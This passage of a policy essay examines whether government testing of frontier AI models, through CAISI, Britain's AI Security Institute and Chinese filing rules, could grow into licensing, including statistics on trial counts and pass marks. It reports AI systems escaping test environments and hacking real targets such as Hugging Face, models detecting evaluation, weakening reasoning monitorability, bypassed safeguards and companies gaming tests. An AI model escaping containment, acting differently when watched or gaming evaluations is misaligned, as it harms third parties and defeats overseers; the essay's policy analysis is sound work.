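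Eric Patashnik's *Reforms at Risk* (2008) compares reforms that lasted with reforms that unraveled. Airline deregulation lasted because Congress closed the board that controlled fares and routes, and airlines spent heavily on new networks suited to competition. The tax reform of 1986 removed many special tax breaks, but the same congressional committees kept control of the tax code and gradually added new ones. By this reasoning, an AI testing body is more likely to last if developers invest in working with it and no rival agency can take its job. Developers might hire liaison staff and build secure access for testers, but these investments are small for such large companies and would work just as well with a different agency.

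Jacob Hacker developed the idea of institutional drift in a 2004 article on American social policy. The federal minimum wage is an example. Congress last raised it in 2009, and inflation has reduced its value ever since without anyone voting for a cut.

A testing body could lose capacity quickly even if its budget stays the same. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it has $10 million a year and a thorough test of one model costs $250,000, so it can run 40 tests a year. If the cost per test doubles every year because newer models can do longer tasks that take longer to check, the same budget pays for 20 tests after one year and only five after three.

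A testing body that cannot block releases will therefore probably survive by providing a modest service to industry, but lose work to stronger agencies and fall behind the models it tests. That could change if its published findings win it allies outside industry.

### CAISI gained access and lost influence

CAISI began in 2023 as the U.S. AI Safety Institute. In 2024, its first agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic gave it access to their major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that these agreements did not make the testing public or cover every frontier developer.

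The U.S. AI Safety Institute survived the change of administration with a new name and mission, MeriTalk reports. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. By May 2026, the taskforce it leads on national security testing had grown to more than 10 agencies, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*.

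On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which extended its work to all the leading American developers without a law. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Carvao reports that CAISI's earlier work with OpenAI and Anthropic had found weaknesses that the companies later fixed. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) described the new agreements as a sharp change for an administration that had put fast innovation first.

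CAISI's standing in the government was already falling. In April the White House had removed its new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. A few days after the May announcement, CAISI deleted it from its website at the White House's request. Gold reports in *‘It feels like early COVID’* that the White House also told CAISI to stop communicating with the public and to stay out of meetings with other agencies. In June officials told it to pause public reports on its model reviews, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

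The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and Collins (*Trump's head of AI safety agency just resigned*, 2026) found no public explanation. In October the administration was planning to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). By then the center had its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), in November the center still had no permanent director and was publishing no research, and its officials were informally reporting to a White House office.

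Some people think working closer to the president could bring the center more prominence and money. It could also make the center's findings easier to suppress. Both may happen, since a tester can have the president's attention and still be unable to tell the public what it found.

CAISI appears to have tested Anthropic's Fable 5 days before the government forced the model offline in June, but Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the evaluation had little influence on the decision to suspend it. Senior White House staff, cabinet members and business leaders argued over that decision among themselves. Nobody in the government or at the companies had a legal duty to consider the testers' findings, and a mandate that only gave testers access to models would not create one.

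### The rivalry over who tests

Patashnik's warning about rivals fits CAISI well. The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself* describes three factions in the spring of 2026. The Commerce Department was building partnerships with companies, national security officials wanted intelligence agencies to evaluate models, and aides close to the industry opposed both.

Executive Order 14409 favored the second group. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), has the director of the NSA decide which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified set of tests. The Commerce Department, acting through NIST, only has to be consulted. Tucker (2026) reported in *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* that two months later, many details of the new process were still confidential.

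The NSA has the better case for running tests on some cyber threats, because it knows what foreign hackers are trying to do. But people in the administration who favor CAISI told Gold that no other agency has the right staff and that the NSA's secrecy rules would hinder testing.

### Who defended CAISI

CAISI had more defenders than the theory would predict. In *CAISI Letter*, Republican Senator Ted Budd (2026) asked the White House to let the center keep testing and, where possible, publishing. He praised its public evaluations of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which had exposed security weaknesses and compared the models with American ones. OpenAI asked for more money and support for the center, and Democratic Representative Ro Khanna wrote to Lutnick about its lack of a director.

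Budd's letter is good evidence for Pierson's second mechanism, because CAISI's published work had won it an ally in the president's party. The letter also shows how much support CAISI stood to lose when the reports stopped. But Budd valued CAISI as a trusted partner for industry and did not ask for it to have power over releases.

The center has received praise more easily than funding. Congress provided up to $10 million for fiscal year 2026, and a loan from a federal technology fund raises the total to about $15 million, Transformer reports. Gold puts the staff at roughly 30. In June the House science committee unanimously advanced a bill that would write the center into law and authorize $20 million a year until 2032, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Jay Obernolte, the bill's sponsor, called that amount insufficient and offered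 an amendment for $100 million, but withdrew it.

A House budget rule limited the committee to $20 million, and its chairman also wanted more, so the low figure is weak evidence of low support. But an authorization only permits spending, and Congress would have to provide the money in a separate law.

CAISI's history is better evidence about voluntary testers than about those with a mandate, because officials could not quietly cancel access that Congress had required. But most of CAISI's losses involved its leadership, publications and place in the government, and a law that only gave it access to models would leave the White House in control of all three.

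### What a statute can protect

The Cyber Safety Review Board had no statute to protect it. President Biden ordered its creation in 2021, and it began work in 2022, modeled on the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes. It had no power to demand documents, but in 2024 it published a detailed account of how hackers had broken into Microsoft's email service, which identified failures and led to changes. In January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dissolved it by memo while it was investigating Salt Typhoon, a major breach of American telephone networks. The transportation board, which Congress established by statute, has lasted for about 60 years under presidents of both parties.

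CAISI had no statute either, but it survived the same change of administration, probably in part because it did work the new administration wanted, such as comparing Chinese models with American ones. A body without a statute can therefore last as long as it is useful to the people in charge, but it has a strong reason to avoid findings they dislike.

A statute would stop officials from closing the testing body with a memo, and it might make skilled people more willing to join. It would protect the director less, because in June 2026 the Supreme Court ended rules that had kept presidents from freely removing some agency officials. Congress would also have to specify the testing body's duties. If the law required it to publish its findings, for example, an order to stop publishing would be illegal, whereas in June 2026 an instruction from the White House was enough.

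### Britain's stronger institute

Britain's AI Security Institute offers the best available evidence on whether a skilled testing body acquires legal powers. The government launched it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in February 2025. Two comparisons with CAISI imply that its budget is roughly $80 million to $90 million a year. ABC News puts CAISI's $10 million at about an eighth of the British budget, while Transformer, counting the loan, puts the British budget at almost six times CAISI's. The British institute also has more than three times as many staff as CAISI.

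The British institute seems to have used its money well. Transformer found that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic published with GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable listed several weaknesses that the institute had discovered and none from CAISI. That comparison may be unfair to CAISI, which was under orders to keep quiet by the time GPT-5.6 appeared. The British institute is also better connected. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, advises the prime minister on AI, and it works closely with the National Cyber Security Centre.

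Before it won the 2024 election, the Labour Party promised binding rules for the companies that build the most powerful models. That November the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said legislation would make the companies' voluntary testing agreements binding and give the institute more independence from ministers. In July 2026 the institute still had no direct regulatory powers, according to Transformer.

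Three years of well-funded testing produced the trained staff that advocates of testing before licensing hope for, but led to neither a testing mandate nor a move to licensing. The delay may have little to do with the institute, since most frontier developers are American and British ministers may worry that strict rules would make those companies release their models late in Britain or annoy the United States government. Britain's drug committee also waited five years for a licensing law, so it is too early to call the AI institute a permanent substitute for licensing. But its experience shows that good testers and a government's promise are not enough to bring a law quickly.

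### How filing became approval in China

China is the clearest case of an AI notification rule that became stricter. Its 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms, the software that decides what users see, required certain online services to file details with the Cyberspace Administration of China. Companies had until ten working days after launch to file, so the filing was only a notice.

The 2023 rules added security assessments and extended the filing requirement to generative AI services with "public opinion properties" or the "capacity for social mobilization". Carvao quotes these phrases, which could cover almost any popular chatbot. Neither set of rules created a formal license for AI models, but in practice companies waited for the regulator's consent. Baidu had limited its chatbot Ernie Bot to selected users since March 2023 and opened it to the public on 31 August, two weeks after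 the rules took effect, once officials had cleared it.

The requirement had thus changed from filing a notice after launch to getting approval before launch in about a year and a half, without a disaster beforehand. By comparison, Congress took 14 years to give the FDA a veto over most new medical devices.

The Chinese case supports the prediction that testing can grow into licensing, but it gives little support to the usual reasons for starting with testing. Evidence from earlier filings did not persuade a legislature to act. The regulator already had broad power over online services, wanted to control what chatbots said about politics, and dealt with companies that could not realistically defy it.

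American officials did something similar in June 2026, when they pressed OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to customers they had vetted. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) treats this as part of a shift in the administration's approach. The White House took control of releases while CAISI, the testing body, was losing influence. Government power over AI can therefore grow without the expertise and published evidence that are supposed to justify it.

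### What moved Congress in 2026

The events that came before the main proposals of 2026 suggest that government test results did not prompt them. This counts against the view that testing leads to licensing through the evidence it produces.

| Month | Event | Who revealed the danger | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic held back Mythos because of its hacking ability | The developer | CAISI's May agreements and the June executive order |
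| June | Researchers got around Fable 5's safeguards | Another company, Amazon | Export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| July | An OpenAI system escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face | The victim | Two House bills with a power to stop models |
| July and after | Anthropic and Meta reported similar incidents | The developers | The voluntary accord in September |

Anthropic's Mythos model is an example of how test results can change policy before anyone gets hurt. Officials became increasingly worried after Anthropic warned that the model was good at finding software flaws that hackers could exploit, according to Broadband Breakfast's *OpenAI and Anthropic Limit New AI Models to Trump-Approved Customers*. The warning was easy to believe because Anthropic gave up sales by limiting the model's release. A government tester would not have that kind of credibility, but it could publish results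 for every company, including those that would prefer not to disclose them.

The June dispute over Fable 5 also started with a test, by researchers at Amazon. Global Government Forum's *US forces Anthropic to shut down latest AI models* (2026) reports that Lutnick's order barred exports of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and their use by foreign nationals. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it cut off access for everyone.

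In July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out complicated cyberattacks. The models broke out of the test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face announced that an autonomous agent had attacked it, and several days later OpenAI identified its own system as the attacker. The danger came from an internal evaluation of the kind that safety laws encourage, at a stage when a developer might not yet have handed its models to the government for pre-release testing.

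Days later, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill that would require companies to build a "kill switch" into their most powerful models. The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in some emergencies, including a loss of control, and companies that disobeyed would face fines of up to $20 million a day, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

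The FRONTIER Act appeared on the same day, 23 July. It grew out of a 269-page draft from early June that would have made large developers hire auditors certified by CAISI, as Cybersecurity Dive reported. The July bill added a power for the commerce secretary to suspend a model. The June dispute over Fable 5 may have prompted this addition as much as the hacking incident, which had become public only about a week before the bill. The bill's limits on other federal powers look like a response to the export controls. The sponsors may have wanted to create a stop power partly to limit the one the administration was already using.

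The political effect of the July incident had weakened by September. *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that Republican Senator John Kennedy tried to pass a kill switch bill that left the switch in the companies' hands, and that he said a broader AI bill "would be impossible" before the midterms. On 29 September President Trump met technology executives and backed "tremendous self-regulation", according to IANS's *Trump plans to rename AI 'superintelligence'* (2026). The companies' voluntary safety accord came out of the same push, and by November the administration had not explained how it would check compliance.

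None of these turning points came from a published CAISI evaluation, partly because the White House had stopped the center from publishing in June. The record therefore can't show what a tester with a duty to publish would have achieved, but it does count against a law such as S.5061, under which results could stay secret. Charlie Bullock of LawAI expects little to happen until someone gets frightened or hurt, and then a sudden interest in strengthening CAISI. A testing law could prepare staff and legal text for that moment, but the events of 2026 give little reason to think that secret test results would bring it about.

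The September accord had no statute behind it and was even weaker than a testing law. It gave members of Congress an easy excuse to wait, but by early December they had put forward three proposals that included a power to block models. The accord did not satisfy the demand for action for long, though a law with an agency, a budget and deadlines might satisfy it for longer.

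## Whether testing can produce criteria for a licence

Even if an incident persuaded Congress to require licenses for frontier models, someone would still have to write down what a model must do to get one. A test report can describe what a model did over three weeks and leave readers to judge how much it matters. A licensing rule has to produce a yes or a no that companies can plan for and courts can review. It needs six things that a report can do without:

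1. The rule has to define the hazard. "Useful to hackers" is too vague, but "can take over a water utility's control software without human help" might work.
2. The test has to be repeatable, so that two competent teams testing the same model get about the same result.
3. A pass mark has to separate acceptable results from unacceptable ones.
4. The regulator has to know the error rates, meaning how often the test passes dangerous models and fails safe ones.
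5. The rule has to specify which updates to a licensed model require a new test.
6. A company that fails needs a way to appeal, with enough access to the evidence to argue that the test was wrong.

Secret tests make appeals difficult. Under Executive Order 14409, the NSA uses classified tests to decide which models count as covered. A company that failed a classified test could not check it for mistakes, but if the government published the test, developers could train their models on it. A second team could instead run new tasks of the same kind, but this would resolve an appeal only if the test is repeatable.

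### What 3,000 clean trials prove

Suppose a regulator tests a filter meant to stop a model from giving real help with biological weapons. Testers send 3,000 dangerous requests, and the filter blocks them all.

Let *p* be the true chance that a dangerous request gets through. If the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible at 95 percent confidence, set this equal to 0.05 and solve for *p*. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so for large *n* the answer is

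*p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

By the statistical rule of three, if a filter has no failures in *n* trials, testers can be 95 percent confident that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*. After 3,000 clean trials, the rate could still be as high as 0.1 percent, which would let through about 1,000 of every million dangerous requests. To rule out a failure rate above one in a million, the testers would need about three million clean trials. That many may be possible for short requests that a computer can score, but not for tests in which an AI agent works for days and an expert then reads what it did.

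The same test can also reject filters that meet the limit. A rule that allowed no failures in 3,000 trials would reject about 26 percent of filters that fail once in 10,000 requests, even though that failure rate is a tenth of the 0.1 percent limit.

The number of retakes allowed also matters. A filter with a true failure rate of 0.1 percent has a 5 percent chance of passing on a single attempt. If its developer can make a trivial change and try again, up to ten times in all, the chance of passing at least once rises to about 40 percent.

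### What pass mark could a regulator defend?

A maximum failure rate is hard to justify by itself, because the harm also depends on how many people try. A regulator could start with the amount of harm it will accept. Suppose officials expect 10,000 serious attempts a year to get help with a biological weapon and will accept one success a year on average. The filter can then be allowed to fail at most once in 10,000 attempts on average, and the developer needs 30,000 trials without a failure to show that it meets this standard.

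Companies and safety groups could dispute both numbers. Nobody knows how many serious attempts there will be, and one success a year is far too many if it could start a pandemic. If officials would accept only one success in a century, the developer would need three million trials without a failure. The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble real use. A determined attacker doesn't send a random sample of requests, so a low average failure rate can hide one kind of request that works every time.

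A two-step rule would be easier to defend. The regulator would first test what the model can do with its safeguards off. A model that could not give meaningful help would need no strict filter, while a more capable one would need several safeguards that are unlikely to fail together. The rule would not require an impossible number of trials, but it would depend on a good test of ability.

A regulator could also require a new model to be no more dangerous than those already on sale. This rule is simple to state, but a similar comparison in the 510(k) route for medical devices allowed small declines in safety to add up.

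### Cyberattacks and biological weapons

OpenAI's blueprint names four main hazards: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction (biological, chemical and nuclear), loss of control, and AI that speeds up its own development. Writing for the Institute for Security and Technology, Fatima Faisal Khan concludes in a markup of the blueprint that none of the four has agreed evaluation methods. Khan finds no accepted measurement at all for loss of control or self-accelerating development.

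Tests of hacking ability come closest to a licensing standard, because a tester can give a model a target and see whether it breaks in. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has compared the hacking abilities of many models. It found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months. CAISI's DeepSeek evaluations also compared models.

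A ranking like this requires a fairly repeatable test but no pass mark. It also suggests a fixed limit on hacking ability would soon be out of date. If downloadable models stay about half a year behind closed ones, refusing a licence to a closed model would keep its abilities from the public for about that long. That may be long enough for utilities to fix their software, which is a reason to license some models after a delay instead of refusing them.

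The regulator would also have to decide what to test. Evaluators normally run cyber tests without the safeguards that a released model has, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). These tests measure the model's ability, but the public uses the model with its filters. A licence would have to cover both the model and the filters, and the regulator would need to test again if the company loosened a filter, even if the model hadn't changed.

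Cyber tests can also be dangerous. AISI gave agents internet access during one evaluation to give them the tools a real attacker has, and in a few runs the agents acted against real people. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how the institute paused its highest-risk cyber tests and resumed most testing around the start of October. By then it had tightened internet access, begun monitoring tests as they ran and reconsidered their design. If a licensing law had required those tests, the pause would have kept every new model off the market, whereas a law that allowed release by default would have let the models out without them.

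Even counting past failures is difficult. Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of cyber tests and found three cases in which its Claude models had broken into real systems. It later found a fourth case in records the search had missed, so a regulator that relied on the first search would have undercounted the failures. The company then widened the search to about 481 million records, used Claude to review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no further cases as serious.

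Tests for biological weapons are more limited, since researchers can't let volunteers build a weapon to see whether a model helps. They instead run uplift trials, in which one group attempts related but harmless tasks with a model and a similar group attempts them without it. In a reply reprinted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei says Anthropic saw concerning results in such trials and cites them as a reason for the company's strict biological safeguards.

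An uplift trial can be repeatable and have known error rates, much like a drug trial, but it lacks an established link between the score and the hazard. If a model raises the share of volunteers who finish a laboratory exercise from 20 to 30 percent, experts can reasonably disagree about how much closer it brings anyone to a weapon. Government scientists with classified knowledge of past weapons programs may be better placed to judge, though Khan points out that no usable arrangements yet exist for sharing such knowledge with civilian testers.

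Safeguards can also fail after passing a test. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's account of the company's latest risk assessment, says Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed 11-month gap in one of its filters. A licence based on a pre-release test would need regular checks after release to catch such a gap.

### Loss of control

A test for loss of control has to predict what a model will do when it has a real opportunity to act against its developer's wishes. The result means little if the model can detect that the opportunity is part of a test.

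In March, METR (2026), a nonprofit that studies whether developers might lose control of their AI agents, reviewed Anthropic's assessment of the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6. Its main objection was that the model's awareness of being evaluated might weaken the alignment test results. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists as a limitation that this awareness may be more common than the company believes. OpenAI's November system card for GPT-6.2 Astra reports that the model showed more signs of knowing when it was being evaluated.

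More trials do not solve this problem. If a model recognizes all 3,000 trials as tests, a clean result shows only how it behaves when tested, and the rule of three cannot be used to bound how often it will misbehave in real use.

Testers have partly compensated for this by reading the reasoning that models write as they work, which can reveal why a model behaved well, but this evidence is getting weaker. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the paper behind those findings, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write that some properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening faster than they had expected. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) says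 the effectiveness and limits of many monitoring methods are poorly understood. A licensing rule based on these methods would therefore have unknown error rates.

METR's October review of Anthropic's August report is a useful trial run for a licensing decision. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophe from its misaligned models was low as of July. Their best guess was that the claim was correct, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They put less weight on the company's safeguards and alignment training. They also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

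A regulator with these findings would approve the models if a licensing law required only that the risk was probably low, but would have good reason to refuse if the law required the company to prove that it was low. The review was relatively lightweight and relied only on Anthropic's internal report, so a regulator with more access might be more certain either way. But Congress would still have to choose between the two standards, because test results can't establish how much proof a law should require. Approval based on limited capabilities would also have to be temporary, because it gives no assurance about a more capable model.

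### Automated AI research

Models that automate AI research are the hardest of the four hazards to define, because faster research does no damage by itself. The fear is that new abilities will appear faster than people can test or control them, so a legislator would have to decide what pace of research is too fast.

Testers are also running out of difficult tasks. In June, METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on what the model could do. METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but it wanted more time, more tests and more information from Anthropic.

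METR (2026) based its September assessment of Mythos 5.1 mainly on information from Anthropic, which included the model's scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR also ran a few tests of its own over ten business days. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, were reporting that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

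Without a decisive test, evaluators have to weigh indirect evidence. In May METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low, and considered a survey of the company's staff weak evidence. METR had far more access for its second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic had also changed its threshold for automated research since its previous report. A company can revise its thresholds as it learns, but a regulator that did so between two companies' applications would hold them to different standards.

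One possible criterion is a speed limit, which Amodei has proposed for AI that helps build its successors. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, writes in the letter *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* that METR found the company's models were probably improving at clearly defined tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR also estimated, with substantial uncertainty, that the use of AI caused most of the acceleration. If the law set the limit at double the earlier rate, Anthropic would be so close to it that measurement error could determine whether the company was found to exceed it.

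A licence for public release might also come too late, since a developer can use a model for research long before selling it. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says that risks now appear earlier, during development. A rule on automated research would probably have to cover models used only inside a company.

### Criteria first or authority first?

People who want criteria before licensing argue that a regulator without a sound test would make arbitrary decisions and lose in court. OpenAI applies similar reasoning even to mandatory testing, which it would delay until CAISI has the skill and capacity to do it. Khan sees a related danger in writing duties into law before anyone knows how to measure compliance. A 2022 law required operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyber incidents, but four years later the definition of a reportable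 incident is still unsettled, so authority evidently does not guarantee good criteria.

The opposing argument is that regulators write good criteria only once decisions depend on them. Until then, nobody has to choose a pass mark, and companies have no reason to pay for the studies that would support one. Drug law fits this account, since the FDA and outside scientists settled what counted as a good study only after the 1962 amendments required proof of efficacy.

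AISI is trying to develop criteria without the authority to impose them. It wants to use three years of testing to help establish best practice that could later inform formal technical standards, and says it is not seeking to mandate requirements. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes it as treading a delicate path as calls for regulation grow louder. Developers can ignore best practice, so the institute may learn which methods work without ever having to decide how much risk is acceptable.

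Waiting for criteria also gives developers influence over them. OpenAI proposes that CAISI develop measures of self-accelerating AI with the companies it measures, using their data. Khan warns that whoever defines the benchmark defines what counts as dangerous, and suggests that the public body publish its methods, have outsiders validate them and keep the final say. Companies that dislike licensing could keep arguing that the science isn't ready, which will usually be partly true in a fast-moving field.

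Binding criteria are slow to change. Khan notes that an American agency has to give notice of a change, take public comments and explain its reasons. If models outgrow a test in six months and a new rule takes two years, the regulator will be applying an obsolete test most of the time. Congress could reduce the problem by writing the hazard and the acceptable level of risk into the law and letting the agency replace individual tests more quickly.

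The strength of each argument depends on the hazard. For cyberattacks, a regulator could begin with a rough standard and improve it as companies contest its decisions. For loss of control, a standard would require a method, not yet available, for learning how a model behaves when it does not detect that it is being tested. A law could force companies to fund that research, but could not ensure that it succeeds by the first licence application.

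### How a veto would change the test

Companies may share more with a tester that can't block their products. METR has no power over releases, and its access has grown quickly. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers a pilot assessment in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. According to a Japanese news report, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), in October Anthropic began giving six METR staff almost the same access to its internal tools as its own risk assessment team, and Anthropic has no right to veto the risk analysis METR publishes. A company might share much less with an agency that could use what it saw to refuse a licence.

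This openness extends only to the tester, however. Anthropic kept the right to redact confidential information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. In December Anthropic refused to give a British parliamentary committee the unredacted report, because the information could help other AI developers. White accepted that this makes METR's work hard for others to verify. Legislators can't easily base a public standard on evidence they aren't allowed to see.

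Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that METR is too close to Anthropic and has too few staff, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. This is a fair criticism of METR as a substitute for a regulator, but it applies less to METR as a source of methods, since METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic in several reviews.

A government tester might not get the same candor even without a veto. The administration forced Fable 5 offline after another company reported a weakness to officials, so a developer has reason to be careful with any agency that can pass its findings to someone who can act on them. Metabolife faced weak rules and still was not candid about its customers' complaints. A company volunteers less under licensing, but the regulator can refuse to decide until it gets the missing data.

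A veto would also give companies a strong reason to game the test. They could raise a model's score without making it safer by training it on similar tasks, or submit version after version until one passed by luck. A regulator can limit retakes and keep new tasks in reserve, though both measures make it harder to run a fair appeal.

Error rates measured under an access-only law, when companies have little to gain from passing a test, may be too optimistic once a license depends on the result. A regulator that planned to use this evidence for licensing would have to measure the rates again after it gained the power to block releases.

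## Whether government testing lends approval to releases

A company can benefit from a government test without gaming it. If people assume a tested model is safe, the test makes a release look approved whatever the testers found.

Suppose S.5061 is in force when the company prepares to release the model that can attack water utilities. The NSA advises the company to wait, but the company releases the model on day 21 and truthfully announces that the NSA had three weeks to test it. A hospital choosing software takes this to mean the model passed, a reporter writes that the government vetted the model, and a senator concludes that the law is working. None of them hears about the NSA's warning, because nobody had to publish it.

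The hospital is falsely reassured and may connect the model to systems it would otherwise have kept separate. After an accident, the developer can defend itself by telling customers, courts and Congress that government experts examined the model first. The senator has less reason to support a stronger law. Any of these effects can occur without the others. For example, a test that no customer has heard of could still help the developer's lawyers.

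In the earlier calculation, false reassurance lowers *w*, the value of the testing law itself, and weaker pressure on Congress lowers *q*, the chance of a later upgrade. False reassurance may also lower *q*, because people who think the government already approves AI models have no reason to demand that it start doing so.

### How much reassurance is justified?

A tested model may deserve some extra trust. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 of every 1,000 new models have a dangerous flaw, and that the test catches 60 of them but wrongly flags 45 of the 900 safe models. Then about 4.5 percent of the models that pass are dangerous (40 of 895), compared with 57 percent of those flagged (60 of 105).

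If the results are secret and companies ignore them, all 1,000 models go on sale as "tested", and 10 percent are dangerous, the same share as without testing. A customer who takes "tested" to mean "passed" would put the risk at 4.5 percent, less than half the real figure. If companies quietly fix half of the flaws that testers find, the real risk falls to 7 percent, which is still higher than the customer believes.

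### What companies and governments say about the tests

There is little direct evidence from the AI industry. Most of it comes from company statements, which show how the companies use the tests but not what readers believe.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes an "ongoing partnership" that gave US and UK government testers access to the company's systems during development. The summary *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI safety* (2025) reports that OpenAI disclosed at about the same time that CAISI had found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent. CAISI's attack got past the product's protections about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. Disclosing a flaw is more candid than claiming government approval, but OpenAI could announce the fix at the same time.

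OpenAI did not feature a government test prominently when it released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The seven points in its *Safety overview* (2026) mention outside attempts to get around the safeguards but no government tester.

In written answers to Congress, Anthropic (2025) cited the testing agreement it had signed with CAISI in 2024 and said it had enabled research on measuring and reducing risks. Anthropic also asked the government to set testing standards, so it was not arguing that the agreement was enough.

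Governments have their own reasons to make the tests sound reassuring. NIST promised in *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* that the 2024 agreements would help advance "safe and trustworthy AI innovation for all". The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* calls the British institute's work "visible proof" of the country's commitment to responsible AI. It is unclear whether either institute's agreements limit how developers may describe a test.

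The boldest claims come from companies that build products with other developers' models. CallSphere (2026), which makes AI products for businesses such as clinics and salons, checks a model's "CAISI status" before using it. Models from developers with active CAISI agreements "clear that bar by default", even if CAISI found problems with the model or never tested it. CallSphere also suggests that its customers cite CAISI evaluations when they vet their suppliers. Yet it correctly explains on the same page that CAISI does not approve models.

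In *Government Will Pre-Test AI from Google, Microsoft, xAI*, the small-business consultant Bowling (2026) called CAISI's testing the closest thing in AI to "a UL listing or a USDA stamp". Electrical goods and meat have to pass an inspection to carry those marks. Two marketing pages suggest that business buyers may be more exposed to this misreading of testing as approval than ordinary users, many of whom have probably never heard of CAISI. Two pages can't show how common the misreading is.

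The mistake became more understandable in June 2026, when officials were approving OpenAI's customers for GPT-5.6 and news reports described those customers as "Trump-approved". OpenAI said this kind of process should not become "the long-term default", according to the Associated Press. Someone who remembers this could reasonably assume that officials could have stopped any model they tested.

A careful buyer can't easily find out what a federal test covers either. The White House finalized its voluntary testing framework in August but had not published it a month later, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The administration later declined to give key documents to a nonprofit that had sued for them, despite an agreement in September, as The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* describes.

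### How people read approval of other products

The FDA has long expected companies to present a premarket notification, known as a 510(k), as an approval, and it has a rule against doing so (21 CFR 807.97, *Misbranding by reference to premarket notification*, 2012 edition). Under the rule, a finding that a device is substantially equivalent to an older one "does not in any way denote official approval". A company that uses its 510(k) to create an impression of official approval is misbranding its device, which is illegal.

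The rule dates from 1977 and stayed in place after Congress gave the agency a veto over these devices. Its wording was unchanged in the Code of Federal Regulations in February 2026. According to FDA's *Labeling Requirements*, a company whose device has gone through the stricter premarket approval process may advertise that fact, because a 1997 law lifted an earlier ban. Buyers can therefore tell from the word "approved" which review a device has had.

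A similar rule for cosmetics, *Misbranding by reference to filing or to statement number*, covers companies that file product details with the FDA. The FDA has to enforce both rules. The law firm Goodwin's *Avoiding Misbranding* (2022) discusses warning letters that the FDA sent to device companies 45 years after the 510(k) rule appeared.

People also overestimate what actual approval means. In 2011 the physicians Lisa Schwartz and Steven Woloshin published an online experiment with 2,944 American adults. *Even brief explanations help patients make better medication decisions* (Henry, 2011) reports that about 39 percent believed the FDA approves only "extremely effective" drugs. A quarter believed it approves only drugs without serious side effects.

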